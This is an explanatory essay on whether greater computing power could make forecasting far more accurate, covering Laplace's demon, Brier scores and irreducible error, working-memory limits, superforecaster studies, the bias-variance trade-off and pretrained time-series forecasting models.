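# Computing Power and the Limits of Predicting the Future

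## The claim, the objection and the parts of a prediction

Forecasting means stating, before an event, what will happen or how likely it is. People forecast by judgement, by formula and, since the mid-twentieth century, by computer. Computing power, the amount of calculation that can be done in a given time, has grown enormously since then, which makes an old question more practical. Could a mind with far more computing power than a human also predict far more of the future, or do limits in the world itself prevent that?

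Kaj Sotala's 2017 article in *Physica Scripta*, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, compares two answers. One is from Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, who argued in 2016 that intelligence is probably limited because the ability to predict is limited. Nobody can simulate the world exactly, so every forecaster uses a simplified model. The model's small errors accumulate as the forecast extends further ahead, until they outweigh what the forecaster knew at the start. An early draft of the article (Sotala 2016) quotes Lawrence's central sentence: "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates."

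Lawrence added a different objection, that reducing the uncertainty in a model takes exponentially more computation. Extra computing power is useless once uncertainty has swamped a forecast, but it still helps if each improvement takes some multiple of the computation needed for the one before. In that case, a mind with a great deal of computing power could still make improvements that humans cannot.

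Sotala accepted the limits but denied that they settle the matter. The existence of a ceiling doesn't show that humans are close to it, or that a machine would need long to go from below the human level to above it. In the abstract of the 2016 draft, Sotala wrote that the limits barely constrain AI's capabilities in practice. Sotala dropped that line from the revised abstract and concluded more modestly that AI could "substantially improve on human intelligence" despite the limits. As stated, Sotala's position and the opposing one are compatible. They differ on how far the best human forecasters are from the ceiling, and that gap may be wide for one subject and narrow for another.

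Both views come from an 1814 thought experiment by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse it all. Nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace added that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it.

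According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), this passage is one source of the common belief that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, would have "ample headroom" above people. If the world is as regular as Laplace supposed, a powerful enough mind could exploit the regularity in any field. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (Lawrence, 2026) calls the all-knowing intelligence a straw man and argues that Laplace's real subject is human ignorance, which makes probability necessary.

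### State, model and calculation

Lawrence (2021), in *Uncertainty, Procrastination and Artificial Intelligence*, summarized Laplace's passage as a formula in which computation turns data and a model into a prediction. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, make the same division in mathematical notation. Here x₀ is the state of a system now, the full set of facts from which its later course would follow, and φₜ is the true rule that carries any state forward by a time t. The prediction is y = φₜ(x₀). A forecaster has to know both x₀ and φₜ and finish the calculation before the time t has passed.

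Laplace's essay describes a prediction for which calculation was the scarce input. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and announced its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The law of gravitation supplied the model and earlier sightings supplied the state, but someone still had to work out how Jupiter and Saturn would pull the comet off its course. Alexis Clairaut did this with what Laplace calls "immense calculations". The added calculation narrowed the prediction from a rough season to a date, putting the comet's closest approach to the Sun at about the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed Clairaut's result.

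Computing power improves the calculation directly. A faster machine can move a model forward in finer steps, or run it many times, and still finish before the event. The effect on the model is indirect. A forecaster who learns a rule from past records can use extra computing power to try many more candidate rules, but the pattern has to be in records that somebody kept. Computation can also improve knowledge of the present state by extracting more from existing measurements, for instance by checking them against one another, but it cannot extract more information than they contain or supply measurements that nobody made.

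Frigg and colleagues illustrate this last point with an imaginary character, the Senior Apprentice to Laplace's demon. She can carry out any calculation arbitrarily fast and has the perfect model, and lacks only exact observations. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a single forecast from a slightly inaccurate start eventually becomes badly wrong. She therefore takes the whole range of starting states that her observations allow, calculates how each one evolves, and reports how likely each outcome is. Those probabilities are as good as her information permits, and she cannot turn them into certainties however fast she calculates.

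Human forecasters are worse off than the Apprentice on every count. Their calculation suffers in particular because working memory can hold only a few of the items they are reasoning about. Computing power could therefore help, at least with the two inputs it can affect. Lawrence has since asked whether anyone could prove that the laws, the data or the computation cannot be reduced beyond some point. Such a proof might yield an impossibility theorem for demon-like minds. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, he says he does not know whether this can be proved.

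### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster with incomplete information should give a probability, which makes accuracy harder to judge because one outcome cannot show that a forecast of 30% was right or wrong. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

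Two versions of the scale are in use, and confusing them doubles or halves a forecaster's apparent score. The version just described runs from 0 to 1, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The other version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and the same person scores 0.5. Sotala reports scores on the 0 to 2 scale, but the calculations that follow use the 0 to 1 scale.

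Suppose the best obtainable information makes an event 30% likely. A forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 40% can expect 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.22. One who reasons that the event probably won't happen, and so says 0%, can expect 0.30. In general, if the information supports a probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

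q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term measures the forecaster's own mistake and is zero when p equals q. The first term does not contain p, so the forecast cannot change it. This term is the irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible forecaster working from a given body of information. In the example it is 0.21, and it would still be 0.21 for a mind a billion times faster with the same information. Good forecasters look close together on this scale because an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

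New information can lower the floor. Suppose a new measurement shows the event to be 10% likely half the time and 50% likely the other half. The average is still 30%, but the expected score is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 overall. The floor has dropped by 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 by which the measurement shifts the forecast up or down. The gain appears only on average, because in the 50% case the forecaster expects a worse score than before. A measurement that revealed the outcome in advance would lower the floor to zero. Laplace already recognized the principle when he called probability relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge.

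A pattern that a computer finds in records people already had leaves the floor where it was and shows that people's error had been above it. Lawrence's case rests on the first term of the formula, and Sotala's reply rests on how large the second term, (p − q)², is for the best human forecasters. Nobody can observe q directly, so an argument from principle can't settle this. A forecaster who does better with the same information would prove that people had room to improve, but the absence of one is little evidence that they had none.

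Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. They reportedly beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. If so, people with less information made smaller errors, and the analysts' errors must have been well above the minimum their information allowed. Sotala acknowledges that the report is shaky. It comes from the *Washington Post* writer David Ignatius, who cited an unnamed project participant as saying the margin was about 30 percent, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it. Even if the report is accurate, it shows that the analysts' forecasts could be improved on but doesn't show how much better than the superforecasters anyone could do.

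Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that forecasting geopolitical events has a high irreducible error and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this task, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They attribute the error to randomness in the events themselves, which is a stronger claim than the definition above requires, since better information can reduce error caused by missing facts but not error caused by chance.

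Scott Alexander leans the other way. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans instead of levelling off near them. Both sides should accept his point that some improvement is possible, because even the best human forecasters have bad days, but that nobody can be right about everything, because some events are unpredictable in principle. The open question is how much improvement is possible.

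### What "far more accurate" can mean

Better prediction most literally means smaller errors on the same questions at the same distance in time. In the tournament's first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 on the 0 to 2 scale and the other participants 0.37, or about 0.13 and 0.19 on the 0 to 1 scale. A year later the superforecasters had reached 0.07 on the 0 to 2 scale. Part of that drop could come from an easier set of questions, since the lowest achievable error varies between questions. Irreducible error matters most directly for this meaning, because it caps how much any forecaster can improve without new information.

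Accuracy can also mean a longer forecast horizon, the distance ahead at which a forecast still beats quoting the historical average. The superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Sotala argues that a modest improvement in reasoning may have produced this threefold gain, because at least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions and so probably did not weigh vastly more factors than everyone else. That inference is fair for horizons of less than a year. Extending it further ahead, the kind of step Lawrence objected to, is harder to justify. Tetlock and Dan Gardner, whom Sotala also cites, found that accuracy on geopolitical events falls towards chance three to five years ahead.

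A third possibility is that more subjects become predictable. In 1456 the comet that Clairaut later tracked terrified people in Europe, who took it for a sign of divine anger. Four orbits later, astronomers had predicted its return and were waiting for it. That prediction needed a new law of nature and old observations as well as arithmetic, so computing power alone would not have been enough. Subjects also differ greatly in how predictable they can be, so a limit on accuracy measured on football matches is a poor guide to the limit for wars. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, and Alexander guesses that even the easiest question about a match might have odds of 90 to 10, while the easiest geopolitical question could be 99 to 1 or beyond. In his figures, skilled forecasters improved on a constant answer of 50% by 0.04 Brier points in sports and by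 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly geopolitical.

The last meaning is reaching the same accuracy faster and more cheaply. Sotala describes how a superforecaster, Bill Flack, estimated whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first studied whether traces could survive in a body for several years. Then he listed ways the polonium might have got there, including poisoning by Israel or by a Palestinian enemy and deliberate contamination after death, and looked into what each would have required. This is slow work for one person. A machine could investigate every possibility at once, and do the same for thousands of other questions, even if it were no more accurate than Flack on any of them.

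Irreducible error does not limit that kind of gain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that speed matters much. In the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that few real tasks require very fast calculation or reactions, and that people build narrow automated tools for those that do. They are probably right about a single forecast with months to spare. The argument is weaker for the many questions that nobody forecasts because a careful answer takes a skilled person several days.

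## How many variables a person can reason about at once

Many causes affect a war or an economy, and a person can keep only a few of them in mind at once. Psychologists have measured this limit since the 1950s. Their figures differ because some count the digits a person can repeat, while others count the variables whose combined effect a person can work out. Forecasters mostly need to work out combined effects, which people can do with only a very small number of variables.

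### Items and chunks

People who hear a list once can usually repeat about seven items from it. In *The Magical Number Seven*, George A. Miller (1956) asked whether this limit is on the amount of information or the number of items. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A binary digit (0 or 1) carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 about 10 bits. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits, so if the limit were on information, people should remember only two or three of the words. In an experiment by Hayes, people remembered about five words, or 50 bits, but only about nine binary digits, or 9 bits. Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of items, which he called chunks. A chunk is any group that a person has learned to treat as a single unit.

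Experts get around the limit by building larger chunks. A beginner at telegraphy hears every dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, and later whole words and phrases, so the same few chunks hold more of the message. Miller also describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith, who practised renaming groups of binary digits. Three binary digits can form eight patterns, which Smith named with the digits 0 to 7, so 101 became 5. He could remember 12 such digits, which let him repeat 36 binary digits. With larger groups he could repeat about 40, while still remembering no more than a dozen chunks.

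Smith also gave 20 other people five to ten minutes to study one of these schemes. Their recall improved, but by less than expected from their memory for ordinary digits. Miller argued that a person who is still translating one group loses part of the next. Chunking saves room in memory only once the translation is nearly automatic, which takes practice on recurring material.

Silent rehearsal and grouping inflate the figure of seven. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed experiments that prevent both and estimated the underlying limit at about four chunks. His later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a range of three to five for young adults. The number of items people can hold also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one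 or two shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about the right number, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) tested a four-unit model against a seven-unit one in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. Both numbers are far below the number of things that could affect an election, so the disagreement hardly matters for forecasting.

### Variables that interact

Remembering four items is easier than working out how they affect one another. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. A drought might barely raise food prices in a country with open ports but double them in one with closed ports. If the effect of closed ports also depends on how much grain is stored, three variables interact, and someone who considers them one at a time will get the wrong answer. Three yes-or-no variables have eight possible combinations, four have 16, and five have 32.

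In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave 30 academics bar graphs that showed interactions among two to five made-up variables. The participants had to complete a verbal description to match each set of graphs. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

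The participants were used to interpreting this kind of data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news summary of the research. Their confidence fell as the problems got harder, and after the four-way and five-way problems they made comments such as "I just lost track," so they could tell that they were failing. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and so make the wrong decision. A working forecaster who drops two of six causes without noticing may not feel confused, and so may not be able to tell that they are failing.

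The made-up variables stopped participants from using chunks they already had, so the result applies to unfamiliar problems. An economist can consider more than four familiar quantities when reasoning about inflation. But chunking has a drawback in reasoning that it doesn't have in recall. *Planning Following Stroke*, a study that uses Halford's way of measuring complexity, gives the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads speed from a pointer on a dial handles one variable instead of three, but while thinking of speed that way, the driver can't tell how it would change with distance or time. Similarly, an analyst who thinks of a government as simply "stable" has fewer variables to keep in mind, but has to break that idea back down into its parts to work out how a rise in the price of bread would affect the government's stability.

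People also get around the limit by splitting a problem into parts and handling them one at a time, as Bill Flack did with the polonium question. This works if the parts are nearly independent. Participants couldn't do this with Halford's problems because they had to consider all the variables together.

### Simulating an economy in the head

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how experienced people make decisions, found a similar limit outside the laboratory. Experts often recognise a situation and know at once what to do. When they don't, they may run a mental simulation. A firefighter planning a rescue might picture where a harness could attach to the victim and whether it would put dangerous force on the body. Sotala, drawing on Klein's 1999 book, reports that such simulations tend to contain about three causal factors and six transitions from one situation to the next. Klein speculated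 that working memory sets this limit.

Klein describes a professor named Andrzej who forecast how Poland's economy would develop after the decision to replace socialism with a market economy. He used three factors, inflation, unemployment and the foreign exchange rate, and traced them through a few transitions. If the government had the courage to drop unproductive industries, he expected job losses to begin in about six months and unemployment to rise from under 1 percent to perhaps 10 percent, which he thought might be more than the government could tolerate. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation, and based their predictions mostly on ideology.

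Andrzej's forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he had expected. He put this down to the government being less ruthless about closing plants than it had said it would be. Plants that made a profit overall also kept their unproductive departments open. Sotala argues that Andrzej could have added the government's caution as a fourth variable, and that this alone might have improved the simulation considerably.

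That is plausible, but it is easy to name the missing variable after the event. The example is also weaker evidence about memory than it first appears. The less sophisticated experts could surely have kept a third variable in mind, but they didn't know that the exchange rate mattered or how it would affect the other two, and more working memory would not have given them that knowledge.

### What distinguished the better forecasters

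Forecasting tournaments offer evidence from many more people than Klein's cases do. If limited mental capacity were the main thing holding forecasters back, people who reason better should forecast much better. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) examined this in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, using two years of data from the Good Judgment Project. The project competed in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The data covered 743 people and more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date.

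The participants scored 0.30 on average on the 0 to 2 Brier scale. Someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. After the first 25 questions, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The best group stayed more accurate than the worst for the rest of the two years, which would not happen by luck alone.

The participants took several tests of reasoning, but nobody measured their working memory. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* notes that people with more working memory capacity do better at reasoning tasks, so these tests are an indirect check. The table gives the correlations that Mellers and colleagues found, with the sign reversed so that a higher number means a closer link with accuracy.

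| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question (updating) | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so intelligence was associated with about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy and updating with about 24 percent. The figure for intelligence is probably too low for people in general, because a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is able. The participants averaged 2.10 out of 3 on a reasoning test, close to the 2.18 averaged by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Practice also seems to have weakened the link, since the correlation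 between accuracy and a test of pattern reasoning fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. We can infer little from these results about a mind whose capacity lies far outside the human range.

Updating has the largest correlation, but much of its benefit comes from new information rather than reasoning. A person who revises a forecast in the final week knows things that nobody knew when the question opened, so the irreducible error is lower. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, while the links with the other measures remained strong. A machine that monitored the news all day would also gain from updating, even if it reasoned no better than the participants.

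Training and teamwork provide the best evidence of cause and effect, because the project assigned people to them at random. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported that both made forecasts more accurate. The training module took about an hour to read. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that it helped in all four years of the tournament. An hour of reading does not enlarge anyone's working memory, so the participants must have been able to forecast better with the capacity they already had.

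The project also put the top 2 percent of each year's forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. They stayed highly accurate two years in a row, even though some had presumably been lucky when they were selected and the group's results should have slipped towards the average. About 70 percent kept their status from one year to the next. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created" and credit their success to a mixture of ability, task-specific skill, motivation and a good working environment.

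One published score for this group looks wrong. Kokotajlo gives 0.14, on the 0 to 2 scale, as the best individual superforecaster's score in the second year. Sotala gives 0.07 for superforecasters as a group that year, supposedly on the same scale, but a group's average can't be better than its best member's score. The 0.07 is probably on the 0 to 1 scale. If so, superforecasters improved much less between the two years than it appears from Sotala's figures.

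There is stronger evidence that the superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away, because this comparison covers all four years of the tournament. Kokotajlo cautions that the ratio might not hold for other subjects, since weather information goes out of date in days while climate information lasts for decades. The superforecasters also had elite teammates, so individual mental capacity doesn't account for all of the extra 200 days.

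### Whether a larger working memory would help

Sotala sees evidence of the superforecasters' limits in their own comments. In November 2014, one of them considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production. The Saudis had large financial reserves and could tolerate low prices. They also needed higher prices to pay for social spending, but might have thought cuts would be futile because falling demand and American drilling were driving prices down. The forecaster concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%." The Saudis did not support cuts, which surprised many experts.

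The answer was good, but the forecaster had listed the considerations and then combined them by feel. Sotala infers that even superforecasters could not build a full simulation, in which each factor acts on the others according to stated rules. A machine with a larger working memory might be able to, and computer models already contain thousands or tens of thousands of variables. Errors would also be easier to correct in stated rules than in a feeling of "no-ish", because someone could find the rule that failed and revise it, as Andrzej could have done with the government's caution.

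Sotala adds that a machine could follow several lines of research at once. Teams of people do this to some extent, and he cites the 2014 study, in which teams outperformed individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. But members of a human team each have to read much of the same material, and they can share what they learn only as fast as they can write and read. A machine could share findings directly between its lines of research, so it might gain more than a team does.

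Sotala takes the superforecasters' longer horizon as a sign that just a few extra variables might make a simulation much better. He also cites Tetlock and Gardner's report that superforecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their probabilities to the nearest 5 percent. Small distinctions, such as between 3 and 4 percent, therefore carried some information, and a mind that weighed more considerations might draw even finer ones.

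The rounding result is weaker support than it seems. Rounding to the nearest 5 percent moves a forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points. If the forecast was exactly right before rounding, this adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, to its expected score on the 0 to 1 scale. Kokotajlo later noted that the true threshold may have been 10 percent, which would raise the maximum to 0.0025. In the first year, superforecasters led the other participants by about 0.06. Even finer distinctions could add very little to that lead.

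Sotala himself raises the objection that adding RAM, the chips that hold a computer's working data, would not let a simulated human brain keep more things in mind, because human working memory is not that kind of store. Some researchers think that people differ in working memory partly because they differ in how well they separate relevant information from irrelevant, which may depend on how the brain's networks are organised.

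In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember word lists of various lengths and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes as the lists got longer, but nearly always by giving another word from the same list. They remembered which words were on the list but not where each one belonged. Oberauer concludes that working memory limits bindings, the temporary links between an item and its place. The results support the idea that people don't run out of storage space. A mental simulation depends on such links because the forecaster must remember which factor is rising and what it acts on.

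The objection is a good one against enlarging a copy of a human mind by adding chips, but it is much weaker against a machine built differently. An ordinary program attaches each value to its variable explicitly, so inflation and unemployment stay separate even among 10,000 variables. Sotala accepts that combining many kinds of knowledge flexibly in one simulation will take much more memory and computing power than the computer models of the time used. Someone, or some learning process, also has to supply the rules, and even twenty factors form 190 pairs, any of which might interact.

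### Why simple formulas beat experts

Another objection is that simple formulas, which have almost no capacity, often predict better than experts. Paul Meehl in 1954, Robyn Dawes in 1979 and William Grove and colleagues in 2000 all contributed evidence for this. Mellers and colleagues give graduate school admissions and parole violations as examples. In politics, Tetlock ran a smaller tournament between 1987 and 2003 in which every group of experts did worse than simple algorithms. Kokotajlo recounts that even rules that just extended the recent trend in each case beat the experts.

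A rule that extends a trend uses one variable, well within anyone's working memory. The experts could consider more variables but forecast less accurately than the rule. One likely reason is that a person given the same facts twice may answer differently depending on mood or the morning's news, while a formula always gives the same answer.

Suppose a forecaster's answers to a question average out at the best probability q but scatter around it with a standard deviation of s. The avoidable part of the Brier score for an answer p, (p − q)², then averages s². A scatter of 15 percentage points adds 0.15², or 0.0225, which is more than a third of the superforecasters' first-year lead. Averaging nine independent attempts would cut that error to a ninth, 0.0025, without new information or additional factors. This may be one reason combining several people's forecasts helps, though their errors are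 never fully independent.

Besides being more consistent than an expert, a formula may give each factor a better weight, because people who build formulas usually choose the weights from many past cases. When a formula predicts better than an expert, that result alone doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. But neither advantage requires considering more variables at once.

The Good Judgment Project's training provides similar evidence. It encouraged forecasters to average several estimates, to use tested statistical models where they existed, and to start from a comparison class, meaning how often similar events had happened before. Trained forecasters then reported which principles they had used in explaining each forecast. According to Kokotajlo, the only principle with a significant positive link to success was the use of comparison classes, which is close to the simplest formula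 there is.

So human forecasters make errors they could avoid with the information they have, as Sotala's argument requires, but a pocket calculator could remove some of those errors. The success of formulas is weaker evidence about what a very powerful machine could add. A simple formula usually adds up weighted factors, so it can process them one at a time. Working memory matters more when the effect of each factor depends on several others, as in Halford's five-way problems. If many events depend on such interactions, a machine could find structure that neither people nor simple formulas use.

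A machine would have to learn those interactions from past cases. Twenty yes-or-no factors can combine in more than a million ways, but far fewer coups or currency crises are on record. A machine that could represent every combination would have no examples of most of them, and it could easily mistake coincidences in the rest for rules, an error known as overfitting.

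## What more computation adds when a model is learned from data

A mind that could consider thousands of variables at once would still have to learn from past cases how they combine, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of cases. Records of 1,000 currency crises would cover less than 0.1 percent of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no variables. Recording one more yes-or-no variable for each crisis would double the number of combinations and halve that share.

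A forecaster can avoid the full table by assuming that variables act alone or in small groups. Twenty variables form only 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five, and a computer can check them all in moments. But the more rules it checks, the more will match past records by coincidence. If the records show whether the government fell in each of ten past crises, a rule no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes. A computer that tries a million such rules will find about 1,000 perfect matches, and none of them will predict the eleventh crisis better than chance. A person who had time to try only 20 rules would probably find none. Extra computing power therefore makes overfitting easier, unless the forecaster has enough records, or some other reason, to reject the coincidences.

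### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a learned model into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

If we collected many sets of records of the same size and fitted the same kind of model to each, the models' predictions would vary. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the true average outcome. Variance is how much the predictions scatter from one set to the next. Noise is the irreducible error, so bias and variance make up the avoidable part, which was (p − q)² in the Brier score.

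The earlier example of droughts and ports shows how the parts trade off. Suppose a drought raises food prices by 10 percent on average in countries with open ports and by 14 percent in countries with closed ports. Individual cases vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the droughts on record are split evenly between the two types of country. A simple rule predicts the average rise over all past droughts, while a flexible rule uses a separate average for each type of country.

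The noise is 6², or 36, for both rules. The simple rule predicts 12 percent on average, which is 2 points off for either type of country, so its squared bias is 4. The flexible rule has no bias, but each of its averages uses only half of the records, so its variance is twice that of the simple rule.

| Droughts on record | Simple rule (noise + bias² + variance) | Flexible rule (noise + bias² + variance) |
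|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 + 4 + 9 = 49 | 36 + 0 + 18 = 54 |
| 8 | 36 + 4 + 4.5 = 44.5 | 36 + 0 + 9 = 45 |
| 18 | 36 + 4 + 2 = 42 | 36 + 0 + 4 = 40 |
| 36 | 36 + 4 + 1 = 41 | 36 + 0 + 2 = 38 |

The simple rule predicts better until there are nine droughts on record, and the flexible rule predicts better after that. Both rules need only a few additions, so a faster computer would not change any number in the table. With 20 variables, the flexible rule would have to estimate a million averages, one for each combination of the variables' values. If the combinations typically differed from the overall average by the same 2 points, the flexible rule would predict better only with more than nine droughts per combination, or over nine million in total.

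A compromise can beat both rules. With four droughts on record, the forecaster could start from the overall average and move 31 percent of the way towards the average for that type of country, which would give an expected error of about 47.8. But the best percentage depends on how much the two types of country really differ, and four droughts are too few to show that. The forecaster would have to estimate the difference from other records, such as those showing how floods and wars affected prices in similar countries.

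### The case for simple rules

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that rules of thumb can be more accurate than complex methods, even when gathering information and computing take no effort, because the rules have less variance. Psychologists usually explain such rules as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy.

They illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of different degrees to random samples of 30 days. A higher degree allows the curve to bend more often. Higher-degree curves matched the 30 days better, but a curve of degree 4 best predicted the temperatures on other days. In an artificial example with a true curve of degree 3, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true curve exactly.

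One rule, called take-the-best, predicts which of two cities is larger. It checks clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, in order of how often each has been right in the past. It stops at the first clue that separates the two cities and bases its answer on that clue alone. Another rule, tallying, counts the clues favoring each city and gives them all equal weight.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested both rules in 20 studies in 1999. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, which calculates a weight for every clue, fitted the known cases better, but both rules predicted better on average. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. It also beat more elaborate learning methods on the city problem. When researchers modified it to account for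 overlap between clues, its accuracy fell to the level of those methods.

Social scientists later found something similar in the Fragile Families Challenge, where complex models barely beat simple ones. But most of this evidence comes from small datasets. Tallying tends to do well when there are ten or fewer cases per clue, the clues overlap, and the outcome is only moderately predictable. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that the better method can change as records accumulate, as it does in the drought table. They also built an artificial environment in which take-the-best lost to the version that accounted for overlap.

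A forecaster with a powerful computer can choose between take-the-best and more complex methods by testing each one on cases held back from the fitting. The case for simplicity is therefore strongest where records are too scarce for this test to be reliable, as with many wars and coups.

### From forecasting contests to pretrained models

The M competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, let forecasters compare methods on the same time series, which are quantities recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly sales. Simple methods did well in the first three competitions, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The fourth, M4, used 100,000 series in 2018. Pure machine learning still did worse than standard statistical methods, but the winner, a hybrid of the two, was nearly 10 percent more accurate than the benchmark, a combination of simple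 methods.

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning methods took the top places in the 2020 M5 competition using gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The competition used retail sales series, which the organisers' paper, *M5 accuracy competition* (2020), describes as grouped and correlated. This structure probably helped the flexible methods, because a model could use what it learned from one product to forecast another.

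Time-series foundation models extend this pooling to unrelated subjects. Developers train such a model once on a huge collection of series, and it can then forecast a new series from its recent past without refitting. It has already learned how large seasonal swings usually are and how quickly trends tend to fade. The drought forecaster needed this kind of outside knowledge to choose a percentage.

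GIFT-Eval, a standard test for these models, has 97 forecasting tasks. Its main measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), compares a forecast's full range of outcomes and their probabilities with what happened. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 matches the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The scores below for Auto-ARIMA and N-BEATS come from *Chronicle* (2026), and the rest come from Meyer and colleagues. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

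| Method | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 |
| Auto-ARIMA, a statistical method fitted to each series | 0.912 |
| N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset | 0.816 |
| Toto 2.0, pretrained, 22 million parameters | 0.496 |
| Toto 2.0, pretrained, 2.5 billion parameters | 0.476 |
| t0-beta, pretrained, 256 million parameters | 0.474 |
| TimesFM-3.0, pretrained, 331 million parameters | 0.456 |

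The best pretrained model has half the error of Auto-ARIMA. On another measure, which uses only the middle of the forecast range, its error is a third lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Gigerenzer and Brighton were right that a general-purpose model does badly when it has few records to learn from, but pretraining addresses this by supplying records from elsewhere.

Some of the improvement could be illusory, because a model may have seen the test data during training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this contamination the main caveat to such results. But Toto 2.0, a model from the computer-monitoring company Datadog, suggests that much of the improvement is real. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report in *Toto 2.0* that they pretrained it only on Datadog's own system measurements and on artificial series. It still led GIFT-Eval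 among pretrained models when they released it in June 2026, although they chose its settings by how well a small version scored on GIFT-Eval's validation data.

Live tests rule out contamination, because the outcomes don't exist yet when the models make their forecasts. In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored eight pretrained models and four classical methods on ten live data streams in June 2026. Seven of the pretrained models had a better average error rank than every classical method, while the eighth, Toto 1.0, came last. The models did badly at sudden changes. When the flow of the Potomac River dropped rapidly, every method the researchers plotted kept predicting too much water. Pretrained models also don't always beat simple methods. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) cites a test on data from cloud computing systems in which the seasonal naive forecast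 beat every foundation model at every horizon.

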